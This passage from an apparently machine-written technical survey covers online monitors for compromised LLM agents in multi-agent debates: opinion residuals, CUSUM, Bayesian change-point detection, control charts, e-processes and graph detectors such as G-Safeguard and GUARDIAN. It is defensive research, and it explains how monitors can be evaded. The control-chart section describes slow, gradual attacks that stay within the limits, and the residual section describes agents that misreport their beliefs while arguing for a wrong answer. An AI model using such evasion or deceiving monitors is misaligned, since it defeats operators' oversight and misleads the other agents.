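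The agents may be returning to an opinion other than their first one. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) assigned stances on climate change, vaccines or gun control to groups of 30 agents and let them exchange posts. Friedkin and Johnsen's model predicted the agents' opinions no better than DeGroot's, and the fitted weight on the initial opinion never exceeded 0.04. Adding a pull towards one opinion, shared by all agents with the same LLM and topic, cut the error in the predicted group average by up to 88 percent. Pokharel and Dantu similarly estimated a hidden "anchor" for each agent from its behaviour. Including this anchor raised R² on new Llama runs from about 0.05 to 0.44, but it made little difference for Qwen3-32B and made predictions for gpt-oss-20b much worse.

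These results conflict less with those of Abedini and colleagues than they seem to. In an ordinary debate, an honest agent's first answer reflects what its LLM tends to believe, so the initial opinion and the shared opinion are probably close. The two can be far apart when a prompt assigns a stance that the LLM would not otherwise take. A monitor for agents with assigned positions should therefore include the extra term.

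The strongest objection comes from *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026), which tested eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters. The study gave each model a prior belief in a claim and a peer's belief, then calculated the model's new belief from its token probabilities. In 22 to 68 percent of updates, depending on the model, the new belief fell outside the range between the two beliefs. Some of this was drift that also occurred without a peer, but 4 to 38 percent of all updates left the range in the direction opposite to that drift. When the two beliefs were at least 0.30 apart, 5 to 24 percent of updates moved away from the peer's belief, which no set of positive trust weights can produce.

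In groups of 12 real agents, DeGroot averaging predicted single rounds reasonably well but could get the final opinion badly wrong. Agents using Qwen2.5-3B gradually rejected a false claim, while the DeGroot forecast rose towards the group's starting average because small errors in each round added up. The attacker's share is also a forecast of final opinions, so the linear model is less reliable for estimating it than for predicting the next round.

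Dhayalkar's title seems to contradict the table above. In his groups of 12, changing the network moved the final belief in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the LLM moved it by up to 0.82. In simulations of 10,000 agents, fixing a tenth of them at the true answer moved the average by at most 0.15 and mainly prevented agreement. But he did not compare a stubborn agent at a hub with one on a leaf, and his agents saw peers' opinions in template messages, without an attacker's tailored rebuttals. His results are a good reason to doubt that general measures of connectivity predict where a group ends up, but much weaker evidence against a hub attacker's advantage in a small debate.

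In a simulated debate on nuclear energy in *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), some political groups moved abruptly towards neutrality, where Friedkin and Johnsen's model predicted a gradual change. A monitor based on that model could mistake a normal jump for an attack. The data in *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) suggest that agents' influence on each other depends only on the current prompt, with no internal state carried over between rounds. If so, the fitted coefficients describe the prompt as well as the agent, and an operator who changes the prompt should fit them again.

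### The opinion residual

A monitor can subtract the model's prediction for each round from the belief that the agent reports. The difference is the opinion residual:

eᵢ(t) = bᵢ(t) − b̂ᵢ(t)

where b̂ᵢ(t) is the prediction from the beliefs in round t−1. This use of the model is an inference from the work of Abedini and colleagues. They suggest that repeated estimates of the coefficients could help agents to adjust their trust, but they do not test a detector of this kind.

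In the running example, every agent gives D a probability of 0.05 in round 3, so the model predicts 0.05 for agent 6 in round 4. Agent 6 reports 0.85, a residual of 0.80. If agent 2 then reports 0.15 in round 5, it has moved by 0.10, but its residual is only 0.04 because the model predicted most of that move.

The residual also shows that agent 6 does not move back. With the same weights as agent 2, it should fall to a belief of about 0.45 in round 5, because all its peers still favoured C in round 4. Its belief stays at 0.85, so the residual is 0.40 even though the change from the previous round is zero. A sequential test could add up such residuals over several rounds.

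The threshold for an unusual residual depends on the LLM. The mean squared errors that Abedini and colleagues report correspond to a typical error of about 0.045 per answer option for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.14 for Ministral-3-14B. Agent 6's jump would stand out with either, but a shift of 0.2 could easily be noise with Ministral. Pokharel and Dantu's results are less encouraging. If the model explains only 12 percent of the variance in belief changes, the residual in an ordinary debate would typically be only about 6 percent smaller than the raw change, and so almost as noisy.

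Short debates make the coefficients hard to estimate. While all six agents hold the same belief in rounds 0 to 3, every set of trust weights gives the same prediction, so those rounds can't show who trusts whom. The alarm for agent 6 still works, because any form of averaging predicts no change in round 4, but from round 5 the monitor needs the weights to predict how far the honest agents will follow. Even where beliefs did move, five rounds were too few for Pokharel and Dantu to estimate the coefficients well. The confidence interval for the strength of an agent's anchor included zero in 46 to 87 percent of cases, depending on the LLM.

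A better approach is to pool many debates and estimate a few coefficients that all agents share. Probine and colleagues compared this with fitting a separate weight for every connection, which fitted the training data better but brought little or no improvement on new data.

Relying on self-reported beliefs is another weakness of the monitor. If a compromised agent argues for D but still reports a probability of 0.05 for it, the monitor finds no residual for that agent. The honest agents who follow its argument then appear to change their beliefs without cause, so the monitor may flag them instead. Probine and colleagues avoid self-reports by estimating each agent's stance from the text of its posts, and Dhayalkar does so by using token probabilities. A monitor could also check whether an agent's message supports the answer it reports.

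The last problem is that an attacker may be present when the baseline is fitted. An attacker that defends the same wrong answer from round 0 fits Friedkin and Johnsen's model perfectly, as an agent with a γ of 1, so its residual is zero. A high R² is therefore not evidence that a group is honest. If agent 6 switches in round 4 and the monitor fits one set of coefficients to all ten rounds, the coefficients will partly adjust to the switch, which shrinks the residual. The honest agents' response to the attack will also become part of the baseline.

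The operator can avoid this by fitting the coefficients to debates without an attacker and keeping them fixed during the run. Comparing a suspect agent with coefficients from honest agents, rather than its own, would also reveal whether it has been unusually stubborn from the start.

Dhayalkar offers an alternative that does not assume averaging. He built a table of each model's measured responses to 49 combinations of its own belief and a peer's, then estimated the responses in between. An operator could build such a table from clean copies of an agent before the debate starts. In one-round predictions for real groups, DeGroot averaging had 1.3 to 4 times the error of these tables, depending on the model. He has so far tested the tables only on beliefs about single claims, with one peer at a time, so a debate with five options and five neighbours would need many more measurements.

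## Testing one agent for an abrupt change while it runs

The opinion residual gives a monitor one number per agent per round, but honest agents sometimes produce large residuals too. With online change-point detection, the monitor checks after each new residual whether the series has become too unusual to be noise. In the general form that Xie describes, it computes a statistic from all the residuals so far and raises an alarm the first time the statistic exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection.

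The scores could come from any signal that a monitor can record. In the examples below, the monitor standardises each score by subtracting the honest agents' average and dividing by their standard deviation. An honest agent then scores 0 on average and rarely above 2.

### CUSUM

E. S. Page introduced CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, in 1954. It keeps a running total S, which starts at zero and changes with each new score x(t):

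S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

The monitor raises an alarm when the running total S(t) exceeds the threshold h. It subtracts a fixed allowance k in every round, so ordinary scores push the total down. The total cannot fall below zero, so an agent cannot use earlier good behaviour to offset later bad scores.

Suppose k is 0.5, h is 4, and an agent changes in round 4.

| Round | Score | Score minus k | Total |
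|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 5.5 |

The alarm comes in round 6, two rounds after the change. The total was last zero in round 3, so the monitor can also estimate that the change came in round 4.

If the agent runs on Ministral-3-14B, whose typical prediction error was about 0.14, a score of 2.5 corresponds to a residual of 0.35. Agent 6's residual of 0.80 in the running example would score about 5.7 and trigger the alarm immediately. Adding up scores therefore helps mainly with changes that are too small to detect in a single round.

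The best value of k depends on the size of the change. If honest scores follow a normal distribution and the change raises their average by δ standard deviations without altering their spread, the best k is δ/2. This is because the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better a score x fits the changed agent than the honest one, is δ(x − δ/2). For a shift of one standard deviation, the best k is therefore 0.5, and the total adds up the log-likelihood ratios exactly.

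For a CUSUM of this kind, *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) proves that the average time to a false alarm is at least e^h. The detection delay is roughly h divided by the KL divergence between the scores after and before the change, which is δ²/2 here. With h = 4 and δ = 1, the monitor runs for at least 55 rounds on average before a false alarm and takes about 8 rounds to detect a real change. Raising h to 6 increases the guaranteed time about sevenfold, to 403 rounds, but increases the delay by only half, to about 12 rounds. The guarantee is cautious, since a standard approximation for normal scores gives an average of about 340 rounds to a false alarm for h = 4.

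A delay of eight scores is too long for a short debate, because an agent that shifts by one standard deviation in round 4 would trigger the alarm in about round 11. No other method can detect the shift much sooner. In 1971, Gary Lorden proposed judging detectors by their worst-case delay, and in 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is optimal by this measure when the operator knows both distributions.

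Operators rarely know how a compromised agent will score, and a poor guess can delay detection. In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) studied the counters that LLM agents use to decide whether a stored solution is still reliable. A typical counter adds one point for each success and subtracts one for each failure. They prove that if such a counter has an upper limit, it works as a CUSUM tuned to a specific change, even though nobody chose that change. Suppose a solution's failure rate rises from 5 to 25 percent. Successes still outnumber failures by three to one, so the counter keeps returning towards its upper limit and drops the solution only after an unusual run of failures. When each failure counts as much as seven successes, the counter detects the change after 41 uses, 5.7 times faster than with equal weights, and averages 160,000 uses between false alarms.

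The same thing happens to a monitor of debating agents if k is too large. If k is 0.5 and an agent's average score rises to 0.4, the total will keep falling back towards zero, and the monitor may take a very long time to detect the change.

Real detectors are also much slower than the theoretical limit. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses CUSUM to find the point in a generated text where a model starts to make things up. The theoretical minimum delay is about 1.3 tokens at a 1 percent false alarm rate. The best detector took 11 to 13 tokens, compared with 31 for a simpler one at the same false alarm rate. These delays cover only the cases each detector caught. A detector can have a short delay because it misses all the hard cases, so delays are hard to interpret without detection rates.

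### Bayesian online change-point detection

CUSUM raises an alarm but doesn't give the probability that the agent has changed. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) calculates the probability of every possible run length, which is the time since the last change. Each new score either extends the current run by one or starts a new run.

The operator chooses a hazard, the probability of a change in any given round. When a score arrives, the monitor calculates how likely it is under each possible run, given that run's earlier scores. It multiplies this likelihood by the run's previous probability and by one minus the hazard, the probability that the run continued. For a new run, it multiplies the hazard by the likelihood of the score, calculated using no earlier scores. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

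This example uses the six scores from the table and a hazard of 5 percent. It assumes that no change occurred before round 4, that scores vary around the agent's average with a standard deviation of 1, and that a change gives the agent a new average drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 8. The score of 2.5 in round 4 is 5.4 times as likely after a change as without one, but the prior odds of a change were only 1 to 19, so the probability of a change rises to 22 percent. It reaches 67 percent after round 5 and 97 percent after round 6. By then, the monitor assigns a probability of 88 percent to a change in round 4 and most of the rest to changes in rounds 5 and 6.

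This method estimates when the change happened and how uncertain that estimate is, without the operator having to specify the size of the change. But the operator must choose the hazard, and in a short debate the choice matters. With a hazard of 1 percent, the three probabilities are 5, 28 and 85 percent. An operator who wants 90 percent certainty would get an alarm in round 6 with the first hazard but not with the 1 percent hazard.

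The list of possible run lengths grows by one in every round. This is not a problem in a debate, and for an agent that runs for months, the monitor can simply drop run lengths with very low probability, as *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) describes. A bigger concern is that the method treats the observations between two changes as independent draws from one distribution, as *Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023) points out. Successive beliefs of a debating agent are not independent, so the monitor should use residuals. Even then, the accuracy of a stated probability of 97 percent depends on how well the model fits the data.

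### Control charts and agents that learn

The control chart is older and simpler than either method. Walter Shewhart invented it at Bell Labs in the 1920s to monitor manufacturing. The operator estimates the average and standard deviation of a measurement under normal conditions and draws limits a few standard deviations above and below the average. Any measurement outside the limits raises an alarm. If measurements under normal conditions follow a normal distribution, limits at two standard deviations falsely flag 4.6 percent of them, and limits at three falsely flag 0.27 percent.

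A Shewhart chart tests each score separately, so it detects large jumps well but smaller, lasting changes poorly. In the example, a chart with limits at two standard deviations raises an alarm in round 4, two rounds before CUSUM, while one with limits at three never does.

All these methods need a baseline, but an agent's normal behaviour may change as it updates what it knows. In simulations by Helm and colleagues, five agents based on GPT-4o mini answered 50 questions, ten of which had correct answers that changed over time. Each agent started with some of the answers and could learn the rest only by asking the others. Agents that never replaced what they knew fell to chance level, about 20 percent accuracy, on the changing questions. Agents that updated their memories did much better, but their behaviour kept changing.

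Helm and colleagues compared the agents' answers over time and reduced the state of the whole group to one number per step. When they set fixed limits for that number using steps 100 to 300, it later drifted outside them and caused repeated false alarms, although no agent was malicious. The number mostly stayed within the limits when they recalculated them at every step from the previous 200 steps.

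Helm and colleagues prove that, because the limits are recalculated, the chart can detect a sudden, lasting shift only until the window contains nothing but shifted data. Suppose a monitor compares each of agent 6's rounds with the four before it. The agent's switch to D in round 4 stands out through round 7. From round 8, all four earlier rounds also contain D, so agent 6 looks normal again.

A gradual attack can avoid standing out. When a score rises steadily, the average of the previous 200 steps lags about 100 steps behind it. If the rise takes 800 steps, the newest score is only about an eighth of the total shift above that average. The rise also increases the standard deviation within the window, which widens the limits. Once the whole window lies within a steady rise, the newest score is on average at most about 1.7 standard deviations above the window's average, however steep the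 rise. Limits at two standard deviations would then catch it only by chance. A steep rise would still be visible at the beginning, while most of the window predates it, so the attacker has to start slowly.

Each condition was simulated 100 times, with a simple function replacing the LLM to save money. A chart with limits at five standard deviations could hardly distinguish the slow, 800-step attack from no attack. The honest agents' accuracy fell sharply after a fast attack and then partly recovered, but it settled at a lower level after a slow attack than after a fast one.

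CUSUM has the same weakness if its baseline comes from recent data. Unlike a Shewhart chart, it keeps the evidence that accumulates while a shift enters the window, but an attacker can still keep each step below the allowance k. With a fixed baseline, CUSUM would detect the attack, but it would also count all legitimate learning as evidence of a shift. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both avoid false alarms about learning and catch every attacker. They have proved only that their adaptive chart fails against some sufficiently slow attack, and the proof requires enough sleeper agents and limits how far those agents can shift the group.

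This trade-off matters much less in a ten-round debate, where the operator can keep the baseline fixed, than in a system that runs for months. For long-running agents, a sensible compromise is to run a fixed and an adaptive monitor side by side. If only the fixed monitor raised an alarm, the cause would be either learning or a slow attack, and someone could review what the agent had learned before approving a new baseline. A slow attack would still get through if the reviewer approved it by mistake.

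Helm and colleagues' chart also needs changes before it can work online. They calculated the position of each step using data from the entire run, including later steps. The chart also covers the whole group, so it does not identify the responsible agent. They suggest a separate chart for each agent, but this would have the same trade-off and multiply the number of tests.

### The August 2026 monitor

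Dubey's *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, published in August 2026, applies CUSUM to LLM agents while they run. At each step, the basic monitor records 43 numbers in three channels: 32 describe the text, four describe token uncertainty, and seven describe the agent's action, including how long it took and whether it caused an error.

A small neural network for each channel predicts the next step from the steps before it. Dubey fits the networks only to healthy runs, so the monitor needs no examples of failure. During a new run, the monitor compares each prediction with what the agent does, scales the error by the typical error in healthy runs, and adds it to that channel's CUSUM. It raises an alarm when the highest of the three totals exceeds a threshold. Dubey sets the threshold so that the highest total exceeds it at some point in only 5 percent of healthy runs.

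The study covers 2,823 runs with three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dubey caused most of the failures deliberately, so their starting points are known. In the result most relevant to agent 6, the monitor caught 66 to 86 percent of abrupt goal changes in four of the five collections of runs that included them. Every monitor that checked for surprising steps missed the slow goal changes. Detection rates for malformed tool data were only 5 to 50 percent.

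In the example runs that Dubey plots, the alarm came one step after each deliberately caused failure began, but these examples don't establish a typical delay. In the study's simulations, the monitor detected 71 percent of failures, raised false alarms in 4.4 percent of healthy runs, and gave an average warning of 4.6 steps. However, Dubey also designed how each simulated failure would appear in the data.

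The CUSUM monitor needs time to accumulate evidence. Dubey compared it with a detector that takes much less compute and measures how unusual each step is, without any memory of earlier steps. The CUSUM monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when a run lasted at most three steps after the failure began, 14 points higher with four to eight steps, and 40 points higher with nine or more. Agent 6 switches in round 4 of a ten-round debate, which leaves six more rounds, so accumulating evidence would probably help a little.

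The monitor performed much worse on AFTraj-2K, a set of agent runs collected by other researchers. With false alarms limited to 5 percent, it detected only 4.8 percent of failures, no more than flagging 5 percent of runs at random would catch. One reason is that 61 percent of the failures ended within three steps. The monitor caught 51 percent of failures where at least nine steps remained.

The baseline also does not transfer between models. After calibration on Qwen2.5-7B, the monitor raised false alarms in 75 percent of healthy Llama-3.1-8B runs and ranked failed runs above healthy ones no better than chance. Recalibrating on Llama brought the AUROC to 0.885. At a high sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random, 36 percent of healthy runs triggered an alarm even though the baseline came from runs at the same temperature. An operator should therefore collect a new baseline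 after every change of model or settings and check the false alarm rate on fresh runs.

Simple checks sometimes worked better than statistics. On one set of tasks, recalculating the agent's stated total from the tool results caught 60 percent of failures and flagged none of the 63 healthy runs. The statistical monitor caught 54 percent and flagged 11 of the healthy runs. When a check failed, Dubey returned the agent to an earlier step and told it which check it had failed. This repaired 45 percent of the failed runs, compared with 16 percent for just trying again. Debates about facts or opinions seldom include anything as easy to verify as a sum, so monitoring them will have to rely more on statistics.

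The study is good evidence that lightweight online monitoring can catch some abrupt failures in LLM agents. It is much weaker evidence about attackers, because the failures were mostly accidents of the kind that looping or broken tools cause, and no peer agent was trying to win an argument.

### The September 2026 reinforcement-learning study

*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, September 2026) studies agents that are small neural networks rather than LLMs. They learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. One agent, the speaker, sees the colour of a target and sends a signal to the other, the listener, which has to move to that target. Both receive the same reward. Halfway through 40,000 training episodes, the researchers changed either the colours of the landmarks or the rule that determines the target.

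Their detector averages the team's reward over eight episodes, measures how much that average fluctuates, and compares the latest ten values with earlier ones. They also tested it without the fluctuation measure, and with the comparison alone. The table shows results for the change of target, averaged over three training runs.

| Detector | Delay in episodes | Alarms before the change | Further alarms after detection |
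|---|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 251 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| Averaged reward only | 104 | 298.3 | 286.3 |
| Raw reward | 18,424 (one run; two missed) | 0 | 0 |

The researchers conclude that using the averaged reward alone is faster but less stable. However, it may only appear faster because it raised alarms so often. It raised 298 in the 20,000 episodes before the change, or one every 67 episodes. If it had continued at that rate without responding to the change, its first alarm would still have come about 67 episodes after the change on average. Its alarms also did not become more frequent after the change. The full detector raised a false alarm only about every 1,900 episodes, so its delay of 251 episodes is unlikely to be due to chance.

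The same is true of the colour change, where the averaged reward had a delay of 52 episodes and about 300 earlier alarms. A fair test of an online detector should therefore include runs without a change and compare the detector's delay with the delay that its false alarms alone would produce.

The numbers do not apply to LLM debates, which end after a handful of rounds. The researchers used only three training runs per scenario and chose the detector's final settings using the same colour-change runs for which they report its results. Because both agents share one reward, the detector cannot distinguish a change in the speaker from one in the listener or the environment.

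### Repeated tests

Even a low false positive rate per test can make a false alarm likely over a whole debate. If a monitor tests eight agents in each of ten rounds with a false positive rate of 2 percent, and the 80 tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm when every agent is honest is 1 − 0.98⁸⁰, or about 80 percent.

Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured the same effect in a monitor for LLM products. These products often use a second LLM, the judge, to score each response, and engineers check the judge against human labels. A common method repeats a statistical test with a 5 percent false positive rate whenever a new result arrives. This method raised an alarm on 75 percent of the data streams in which nothing had changed. In streams with a change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change.

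CUSUM makes false alarms rarer but does not eliminate them. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, normal scores cause a false alarm about once every 340 rounds. Eight agents produce 80 scores per debate, so the operator would see a false alarm in roughly one in four debates, or slightly fewer because each agent's total starts at zero.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the debate below 5 percent, each of the 80 tests can have a false positive rate of at most 0.0625 percent. If the scores are normally distributed, this raises the threshold from 2.1 to 3.2 standard deviations. None of the scores in the CUSUM example would reach that threshold, so the monitor would miss that agent unless it also combined evidence across scores.

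Another remedy is to set the threshold for the whole run, as Dubey does. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) add a guarantee to this approach. They record the highest score in each of a set of successful agent runs, then choose a threshold that, with a stated confidence, no more than a chosen share of future successful runs will exceed. They need at least 59 runs to be 95 percent confident that the false alarm rate is at most 5 percent. With exactly 59, the threshold is the highest score in any of them, so it is rather sensitive to one odd run. For a debate, the operator could record the highest score of any agent in any round, so that one threshold covers all 80 tests.

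A monitor can also remain valid however often its results are checked. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines such a monitor as one whose probability of *ever* raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit. CUSUM does not meet this definition, because it will raise a false alarm if an honest agent runs for long enough.

An e-process lets a monitor check an agent after every round while limiting the total probability of a false alarm. It works like a gambler's capital, which starts at 1. In each round, the monitor multiplies the capital by a factor that depends on the new score and has an average of at most 1 if the agent is honest. Ville's inequality then guarantees that, for an honest agent, the probability of the capital ever reaching 20 is at most 5 percent, so the monitor can use 20 as its alarm threshold.

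With the scores from the CUSUM example, a suitable factor is e^(x − 0.5). The capital falls to 0.30 by round 3, then rises to 2.2, 11 and 74 over the next three rounds. It passes the threshold of 20 in round 6, the same round in which CUSUM raises its alarm. Covering eight agents with one 5 percent limit raises the threshold to 160, which delays the alarm by at least one round.

The disadvantage is that honest rounds reduce the capital. After 20 honest rounds, the capital in this example would typically be about e⁻¹⁰, so if the agent were then compromised, it would take a lot of evidence just to bring the capital back to 1. Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in reliability counters without an upper limit. Starting a new e-process for each debate avoids most of this problem, but then the 5 percent limit applies to each debate separately.

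Strict guarantees can also make a monitor slow or insensitive. According to *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), setting the threshold from sample runs gives a weaker guarantee than Ville's inequality but can detect more failures in practice. Sadhuka and colleagues combine the two methods by learning a likelihood ratio from a few hundred labelled runs, then setting its threshold using held-out runs. Across six datasets and three agents, this controlled false alarms better and detected more failures than using the original scores directly. However, they were predicting whether a run would fail, which is a different problem from detecting that an agent has changed.

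For a debate, the whole-run threshold is probably the best starting point. Debates are short and take little compute to repeat, so an operator can easily collect a few hundred honest ones. An e-process makes more sense for an agent whose run has no natural end.

### Dependence between rounds

The 80 percent figure assumes independent tests. If each agent's ten tests always gave the same result, the chance of at least one false alarm in the debate would fall to 15 percent, and if all 80 tests gave the same result, it would be 2 percent. When tests are dependent, fewer debates may therefore have a false alarm, but those that do may have many at once.

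Dependence between scores usually makes CUSUM less reliable. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses CUSUM to decide when a model has reasoned for long enough, notes that the classical theory assumes independent scores from one distribution. Debating agents violate this assumption. Suppose agent 2 is honest but slightly more open to its peers than the baseline predicts, so that it scores 1.0 in every round. No single score is unusual, but with k = 0.5 the total grows by 0.5 per round and passes the threshold of 4 in round 9. CUSUM has detected a real and lasting difference between the agent and a poor baseline, not a change in the agent.

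The Bonferroni correction does not require the tests to be independent, although it is stricter than necessary when they overlap. A threshold based on whole runs allows any dependence within a run, because the sample runs contain the same dependence. However, the new debate must resemble the sampled ones. Otherwise false alarms can become frequent, as in Dubey, where the false alarm rate was 75 percent after a change of model.

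An e-process also allows dependent scores, provided that each factor averages at most 1 for an honest agent *given everything that has happened so far*. The baseline therefore has to account for the messages the agent has read. If the linear opinion model underestimates how far an honest agent will move after reading four arguments for D, the factor will average more than 1 and Ville's inequality will no longer apply.

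Before using the monitor, the operator can check whether an agent's residual in one round of an honest debate helps predict its residual in the next. If it does, the operator can improve the baseline or raise the threshold until the false alarm rate is acceptable. That rate needs to be measured on complete honest debates, because tests on shuffled or isolated rounds would hide the dependence between residuals.

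### Changes in the scoring model

When an LLM scores an agent's behaviour, a sudden shift in the scores may come from a change in that LLM rather than in the agent. For example, a provider might update the model that estimates each agent's stance from its messages, and every agent would then appear to change in the same round.

Yitao Li separates the two cases with a fixed set of human-labelled examples. The judge scores one of these at regular intervals, and a second e-process tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels. Changes in the monitored system cannot affect these examples, so an alarm from this e-process indicates that the judge has changed. If both e-processes raise an alarm within a set interval, the method attributes the change to the judge, because the other alarm relied on the judge's scores.

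The method correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in all 60 runs in which a different Gemini model secretly replaced the original, and in 110 of 120 runs in which the judge received stricter instructions. In the runs with stricter instructions, the check on the judge could raise its alarm up to 300 items after the main alarm and still count as correct. A debate is far shorter than that, so an operator would have to test the judge between debates, or have it score a batch of fixed examples as soon as several agents appear to shift together.

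## Finding the agent that differs from its neighbours

A monitor that compares each agent only with its own past can raise many false alarms when the whole task changes. Suppose a search tool finds a new document in round 4 of the six-agent debate, and every agent raises its probability for D from 0.05 to 0.60. All six may trigger an alarm, although nobody has compromised any of them. A monitor that compares the agents with each other would not flag this change, because they moved together.

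The same comparison identifies agent 6 when it switches alone. A simple measure is the average gap between an agent's probability for D and those of the other five. In round 4, agent 6 is at 0.85 and the others are at 0.05, so agent 6's average gap is 0.80. The honest agents differ only from agent 6, so each has an average gap of 0.16.

But the comparison becomes less reliable as the attack succeeds. If agents 2 and 4 also move to 0.85, three agents favour D and three favour C, and every agent has an average gap of 0.48. If agent 3 then follows, the gap falls to 0.32 for the four agents that now favour D and rises to 0.64 for the two that still favour C, so the monitor would flag the two that are right. Comparing agents therefore works best in the first rounds after a switch, before the attacker has persuaded many others.

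### Turning a discussion into a graph

Most systems of this kind compare the agents' messages rather than their reported probabilities. They use graph anomaly detection, which looks for agents or links that do not fit the rest of the communication graph. Each agent is a node, described by an embedding of its messages, and each message is an edge from the sender to the reader.

A graph neural network then processes the graph in layers. In each layer, a node combines its own numbers with a summary of the numbers from the agents it reads. After one layer, the numbers for agent 2 also reflect its neighbours, and after two they reflect its neighbours' neighbours. In a star, any two leaves are two steps apart, so information passes between them only after the second layer. The model uses the final numbers to calculate how badly each agent fits in.

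A supervised detector learns to identify attackers from discussions in which they are labelled. It can become very good at recognising those attacks but may miss one that looks different. An unsupervised detector uses no labels and looks for agents that depart from the usual pattern. It could catch a new kind of attack, but it may also flag an honest agent that disagrees with everyone else because it is right. It also has little data to learn from, since a debate often has fewer than ten agents. Researchers developed many of these methods for fraud detection and social networks, where a graph can have thousands of nodes.

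### G-Safeguard

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a supervised detector on discussions between GPT-4o mini agents, some of which the researchers had made attackers. The agents' networks ranged from sparse to fully connected. In the prompt attacks, the attackers had instructions to steer the others towards wrong answers to general-knowledge, reasoning or maths questions. The tool attacks used InjecAgent, a collection of malicious instructions for agents that use tools. In the memory attacks, the researchers inserted false messages into the attackers' context.

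At the end of each discussion round, G-Safeguard embeds everything each agent has written so far and everything each pair of agents has exchanged. Its graph network uses these embeddings to estimate the probability that each agent is under attack. G-Safeguard then cuts the outgoing links of the agents it flags, so the other agents no longer receive their messages from the next round on.

The researchers measured the share of agents that behaved maliciously or answered incorrectly, so the figure includes ordinary mistakes. In a star network of DeepSeek-V3 agents answering CommonsenseQA questions, this share rose from 25 percent in round 0 to 74 percent in round 3 without a defence. With G-Safeguard, it reached 29 percent. On average across models and networks, G-Safeguard lowered the share by about 21 percentage points for prompt attacks on CommonsenseQA, 22 for prompt attacks on MMLU, 13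 for tool attacks and 16 for memory attacks.

The averages hide some failures of the defence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, tool attacks did more damage with the defence than without it in all four network layouts. In the star layout, for example, the share rose from 17 to 25 percent. On the maths questions, the defence often had little to prevent, because attacks hardly spread even without it.

A G-Safeguard detector trained on eight agents also worked in much larger groups without retraining. In a group of 65 agents, 51 percent were behaving badly after three rounds without G-Safeguard, compared with 12 percent with it. In groups whose agents had different roles, G-Safeguard identified attackers with more than 80 percent accuracy. That figure does not show how many honest agents it cut off, so an operator would still need to measure the false positive rate on discussions without an attacker.

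All of these attackers were hostile from the start, and the results by round suggest that G-Safeguard identified them almost immediately. In the DeepSeek star, after a single exchange, 29 percent of agents were behaving badly with the defence and 48 percent without it. G-Safeguard must therefore have cut links after round 0, when each agent had written only one message. It had no earlier behaviour to compare with, so it can't have detected a change and was relying on what it had learned about how attackers write.

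Success against such attackers does not show that G-Safeguard would detect agent 6. If agent 6's first argument for D resembled the training attacks, G-Safeguard might detect it in round 4. However, G-Safeguard embeds an agent's whole record, and by then agent 6 would have written four honest messages, which could easily hide the one hostile message.

Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that some agents will already have been misled by the time G-Safeguard identifies an attacker. Cutting the attacker's links does not correct those agents, and they can keep repeating the wrong answer.

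### GUARDIAN

*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) works without labelled attacks. It represents each agent in each round as a separate node, so the graph grows as the discussion continues. One part of the model compresses each round's graph into short lists of numbers, and another combines these lists across rounds. Two decoders then reconstruct the latest messages (as embeddings) and the links between the agents. Compression keeps common patterns but loses some detail, so an unusual message should be hard to reconstruct. Each agent's reconstruction error is its anomaly score.

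GUARDIAN trains on the discussions it monitors. After each round, it continues training on the graph so far, leaving out agents it has already removed. It then removes the agent with the highest anomaly score for the rest of the discussion. Training this way suits an operator who has no attack data, but the attack can become part of the baseline, as it can with the opinion model.

In one maths problem that the researchers describe, four agents disagreed after the first round and GUARDIAN removed the malicious one. The other three still disagreed, so it removed another, which was not malicious but had made up part of its answer. The last two agreed on the correct answer. The second removal helped here, but half the group was now gone. If the three remaining agents had had an honest disagreement, GUARDIAN might have removed the one that was right.

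The main tests used four agents and 100 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU, competition maths, fact-checking and biographies of computer scientists. One randomly chosen agent was malicious from the first round. The researchers scored GUARDIAN on whether the agent it picked in each round was really anomalous, giving more weight to earlier rounds. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, this detection rate was 84 percent on MMLU, 86 percent on maths, 93 percent on fact-checking and 72 percent on biographies. The rate isn't the share of attackers caught, and the researchers give no false positive rate.

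With GPT-4o under attack, ordinary debate reached 70.2 percent accuracy on MMLU and 45.2 percent on maths, while GUARDIAN reached 81.5 and 72.1 percent. DyLAN, an earlier system that selects agents for their usefulness and has no specific defence against attacks, reached 80.1 and 70.3 percent, so much of GUARDIAN's gain may not come from recognising the attacker.

A version of GUARDIAN that uses only the current round scored 80.5 percent on MMLU and 71.3 percent on maths, so including the earlier rounds added about one percentage point. The small gain is unsurprising because the attacker had no history of honest behaviour. History might be much more useful against agent 6, but these tests cannot show that. But in a maths test with seven GPT-3.5 Turbo agents and no attacker, where the problem was agents repeating each other's errors, including the earlier rounds lowered accuracy from 53.2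 to 45.5 percent.

### XG-Guard

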